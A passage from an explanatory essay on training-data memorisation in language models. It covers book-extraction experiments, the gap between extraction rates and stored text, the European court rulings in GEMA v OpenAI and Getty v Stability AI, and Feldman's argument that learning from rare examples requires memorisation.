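| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Even at the lowest threshold of 0.1%, both Llama models in the table had less than 2% coverage of most books, though coverage of many others was above 10%. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce almost all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984* in 50-token pieces. When Cooper and colleagues gave it only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and used no random sampling, it produced nearly the whole novel almost word for word. But the same model could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3.

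They also checked whether the test would count text that a model had never trained on. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only four small parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These parts contained famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama, which were probably elsewhere in Phi 4's training data. The researchers then tested the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the training data for Llama 3.1 ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold. In one of these novels, every continuation apart from those exceptions had a probability below one in a million billion.

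The high coverage of *Harry Potter* therefore can't come from good guessing. But the test doesn't show which documents the wording came from. Text from a popular novel also appears in other pirated copies, in reviews and on fan sites, and the researchers chose some popular books because they expected such duplicates to increase memorisation. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also studies extraction, but from deployed products.

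### Why an extraction rate is not the share of text stored

OLMo's 2.19% rate depends heavily on how researchers run the test, even when the weights stay the same, so it does not measure the share of its training text that the model stored.

A longer prompt usually raises the rate at which a model reproduces its training text. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B between 25 and 800 tokens before each continuation from the Coates book, and with longer prompts the model reproduced passages that it had missed with shorter ones. The gains became smaller as the prompts grew, and the model failed to reproduce some parts of the book at every length tested. The weights already contained the information needed to produce the extra passages, so the rate from a 25-token test would have understated what the model could reproduce.

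The choice of passages matters too. Leybzon and Kervadec tested only the openings of documents, where titles and standard notices are common. A random sample of 10,000 passages from Books3 would probably include none from *1984*, which is one of almost 200,000 books. The average would be accurate for the collection but would not show that the model could reproduce this novel.

Even for a single book, the extraction rate (the share of continuations the model reproduces) can be much lower than the coverage (the share of characters that fall inside at least one reproduced continuation). A 50-token continuation in a novel is roughly 200 characters long, so if a new passage starts every 10 characters, each character falls inside about 20 continuations. If each continuation had an independent 10% chance of being reproduced, the extraction rate would be 10%, but the coverage would be $1-0.9^{20}$,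 or about 88%. The real difference is smaller because neighbouring passages share most of their text and tend to succeed or fail together. Even so, coverage figures from the books study can't be compared directly with the rates for Pythia and OLMo.

The result also depends on the decoding rule. Enough random attempts reproduced several times as many of the Enron passages as greedy decoding did. How often a passage must appear to count matters too. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* is 43% if each passage must appear in at least half of all attempts, and 91% if one in a hundred is enough.

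An extraction rate can also overstate how much training text a model has stored, because it includes strings that the model completes from a pattern or template. The rate therefore measures how much text a particular test can extract, and is not a lower or upper bound on the share of training text in the weights.

### Is any training text in the weights?

The claim that models store no training text usually comes from companies defending copyright cases. They argue that the weights hold only abstract statistical patterns, and that any copying happens when a user writes a prompt that forces the text out. OpenAI made this argument after The New York Times sued it, and called the newspaper's prompts "misuse". *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's version. Cowen wrote that if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and translate the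 digits into English, you can find that day's lead article in the Times, so the newspaper might as well sue the toothpick company.

In the toothpick case, the instructions for finding the article have to contain the article. We can check whether a model's prompt likewise contains the text it produces by comparing the amount of information in each. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a ten-token prompt can carry at most about 170 bits. A novel of 100,000 tokens would need about 300,000 bits at 3 bits per token. When a model produces nearly all of *Harry Potter* from the book's first few words, the prompt can have supplied almost none of the necessary information.

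Counting bits isn't enough for the usual short test, because a 50-token prompt can carry up to 850 bits and the next 50 tokens might need only about 150. In theory, someone could design a prompt that encodes its own continuation. But the first half of a passage from a novel isn't such a code, and the books published in 2025 show that a model normally can't work out the second half from it.

Liu and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, give a more careful version of the denial in a footnote. They call an example memorised if the right prompt, often written with knowledge of the training data, can make a model generate a near-copy of it. They do not mean that the model "contains" its training data in the sense that someone could retrieve any item from it without specialised software or algorithms.

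The strongest reason for this caution is that a model doesn't work like a database. A database can list its records and return any of them in full, but a model can't list the passages it can reproduce, and for most training documents no known prompt brings back the text. Testers usually have to supply part of the passage first. The experiments with twin models also suggested that the weights have no separate place for each document, since parts that had never trained on a passage helped to produce it. A retrained model could still complete about 40% of the strings that Liu and colleagues had deleted, so an exact completion doesn't prove that the model stored that string from an exact copy.

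Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that memorised text is in the model. They say a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of it. Their definition covers reconstruction by any means, not only by ordinary prompting. They reason that if the prompt doesn't contain the text, the information must come from the weights, because it has no other possible source.

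Memorisation therefore happens during training, and the output only reveals it. Suppose a company adds a filter that blocks any answer matching a known novel. Users can no longer get the novel, but the weights haven't changed, and someone who obtained them could run the model without the filter. This matters especially for open-weight models, because their developers distribute the weights.

The two positions are compatible. Liu and colleagues deny that anyone can retrieve an arbitrary item from a model, while Cooper and Grimmelmann argue only that a model contains some items, and accept that much of what it does is generalising. Needing special software to retrieve a text is also weak evidence that the model doesn't contain it, since people need software to read a compressed file too.

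The deletion experiments are a more serious problem for the definition because they make it hard to say which "specific piece" of training data a model has memorised. If a model learned a paragraph of *Harry Potter* mainly from fan sites, it might still produce that paragraph after its developers deleted the novel. The weights would contain the wording in either case, but it would be a mistake to trace it to the copy in Books3. The results for *Harry Potter* and *1984* refute the general claim that models store no training text, but they don't show which copies the models learned it from, and they are little evidence about a book such as *Sandman Slim*.

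### Two courts on copies in weights

Within a week of each other, two European courts reached opposite conclusions about whether model weights contain copies of training data. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German society that manages music authors' rights, in a case about the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o do not store specific texts and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, simple requests for a song's lyrics produced large parts of them almost unchanged, and the court held that the lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. GEMA did not have to show where in the model the lyrics were. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains that the court treated the parameters as a reproduction even if they hold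 the text only as probability values.

A week earlier, on 4 November, the High Court had reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), a case about the image-generating model Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that the model's weights do not store the photographs used in training and are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". She therefore rejected the argument that the model was an infringing copy.

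However, the court didn't have to weigh competing evidence on this point because, as the law firm Wiggin (2025) explains, Getty accepted that the weights did not store a copy of any particular work. Getty argued instead that a model could be an infringing copy because developers had made copies while training it, but the judge rejected that reading of the law. Her ruling is therefore of little help in deciding whether a language model that can recite a song contains the lyrics, whereas the Munich court had evidence of such recitations.

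In GEMA's later case against the music generator Suno, the Munich court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). These formats discard some detail but still hold a recognisable copy, so the comparison explains why a few wrong words in an output don't show that the model lacks the text. The comparison is less apt in other respects, because a JPEG file reliably gives back the picture saved in it, whereas a model gives back only a small part of its training data and its weights serve many other purposes.

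Neither of the 2025 rulings is final. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright*. The company says the ruling against it rests on a misunderstanding and that its models don't store copies that users can simply call up, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). In London, the judge allowed Getty to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy, as Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI* reports. Getty is taking its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

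### When good predictions depend on single examples

The remaining claim is that a model's useful abilities come from general patterns. There is fairly good evidence for this in reasoning, from the results on newly written olympiad problems and from the curvature edit, which left logic scores almost intact. But the edit damaged arithmetic and factual recall more, so those abilities may depend partly on details that appear in few texts.

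There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that good performance always comes from general patterns. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman studies programs that learn to label inputs, for example by naming the animal in a photograph. He defines a program as memorising an example's label if it gives that label after training on the example but probably would not have done so otherwise. He argues that the main obstacle to accuracy is having too few examples of rare and unusual cases (the "long tail"), and that a program may need to memorise single examples to get close to the lowest possible error.

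Suppose a program identifies birds. Common species make up 90% of photographs, and 1,000 rare species share the other 10% equally. A training set of 10,000 photographs has an average of one photograph per rare species. By chance, about 368 of the rare species don't appear at all, 368 appear once and 264 appear more than once. Assume the program learns every species that appears at least twice and labels every other rare species as a common one.

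If the program ignores species it has seen only once, it fails on 736 rare species, or about 7.4% of new photographs. If it memorises the label of the only photograph it has of a species and uses that label for similar birds, it fails only on the 368 species it has never seen, or about 3.7%, which halves its error. No general rule could do the same, because the other photographs contain no information about what these birds are called.

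The program has no way to identify in advance which single examples will be useful. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that a mislabelled photograph looks statistically the same during training as a good example of a rare group. A program that memorises the useful examples will therefore also memorise some errors. These errors have little effect on accuracy if few later photographs resemble the mislabelled ones, but they can reduce it when wrong labels are common.

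The benefit also depends on the shape of the tail. If a million rare species shared the same 10% of photographs, the training set would contain about 1,000 of those species, nearly all only once. They would make up 0.01% of new photographs, so memorising their labels would hardly change the error. Feldman's argument applies only when some cases are rare enough to appear once in training but common enough to come up again.

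The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later experiments supported the theory for images and for language tasks. It expresses less confidence that the formal settings in this line of work resemble typical datasets. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first check of the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorisation also helps a model handle new cases by letting it combine what it memorised from rare examples.

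We can apply the argument to a language model by treating the next token as the label and the text before it as the input. In the earlier example of the invented town, a model that learned the year of the first mayor's election from a single passage has memorised that year in Feldman's sense. But the model can give the year and still fail an exact-match test on the passage, because giving the year doesn't require the rest of the wording.

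Feldman's argument doesn't explain why a model would keep 50 tokens in their original order. A label contains little information and can help with other inputs of the same kind, whereas most of a document's exact wording will never be useful again. Exact wording does help when other documents repeat it, as with licences, Bible verses and famous quotations. A model that has stored the text of a licence predicts the next source file containing it better than a model that has learned only how licences are usually written.
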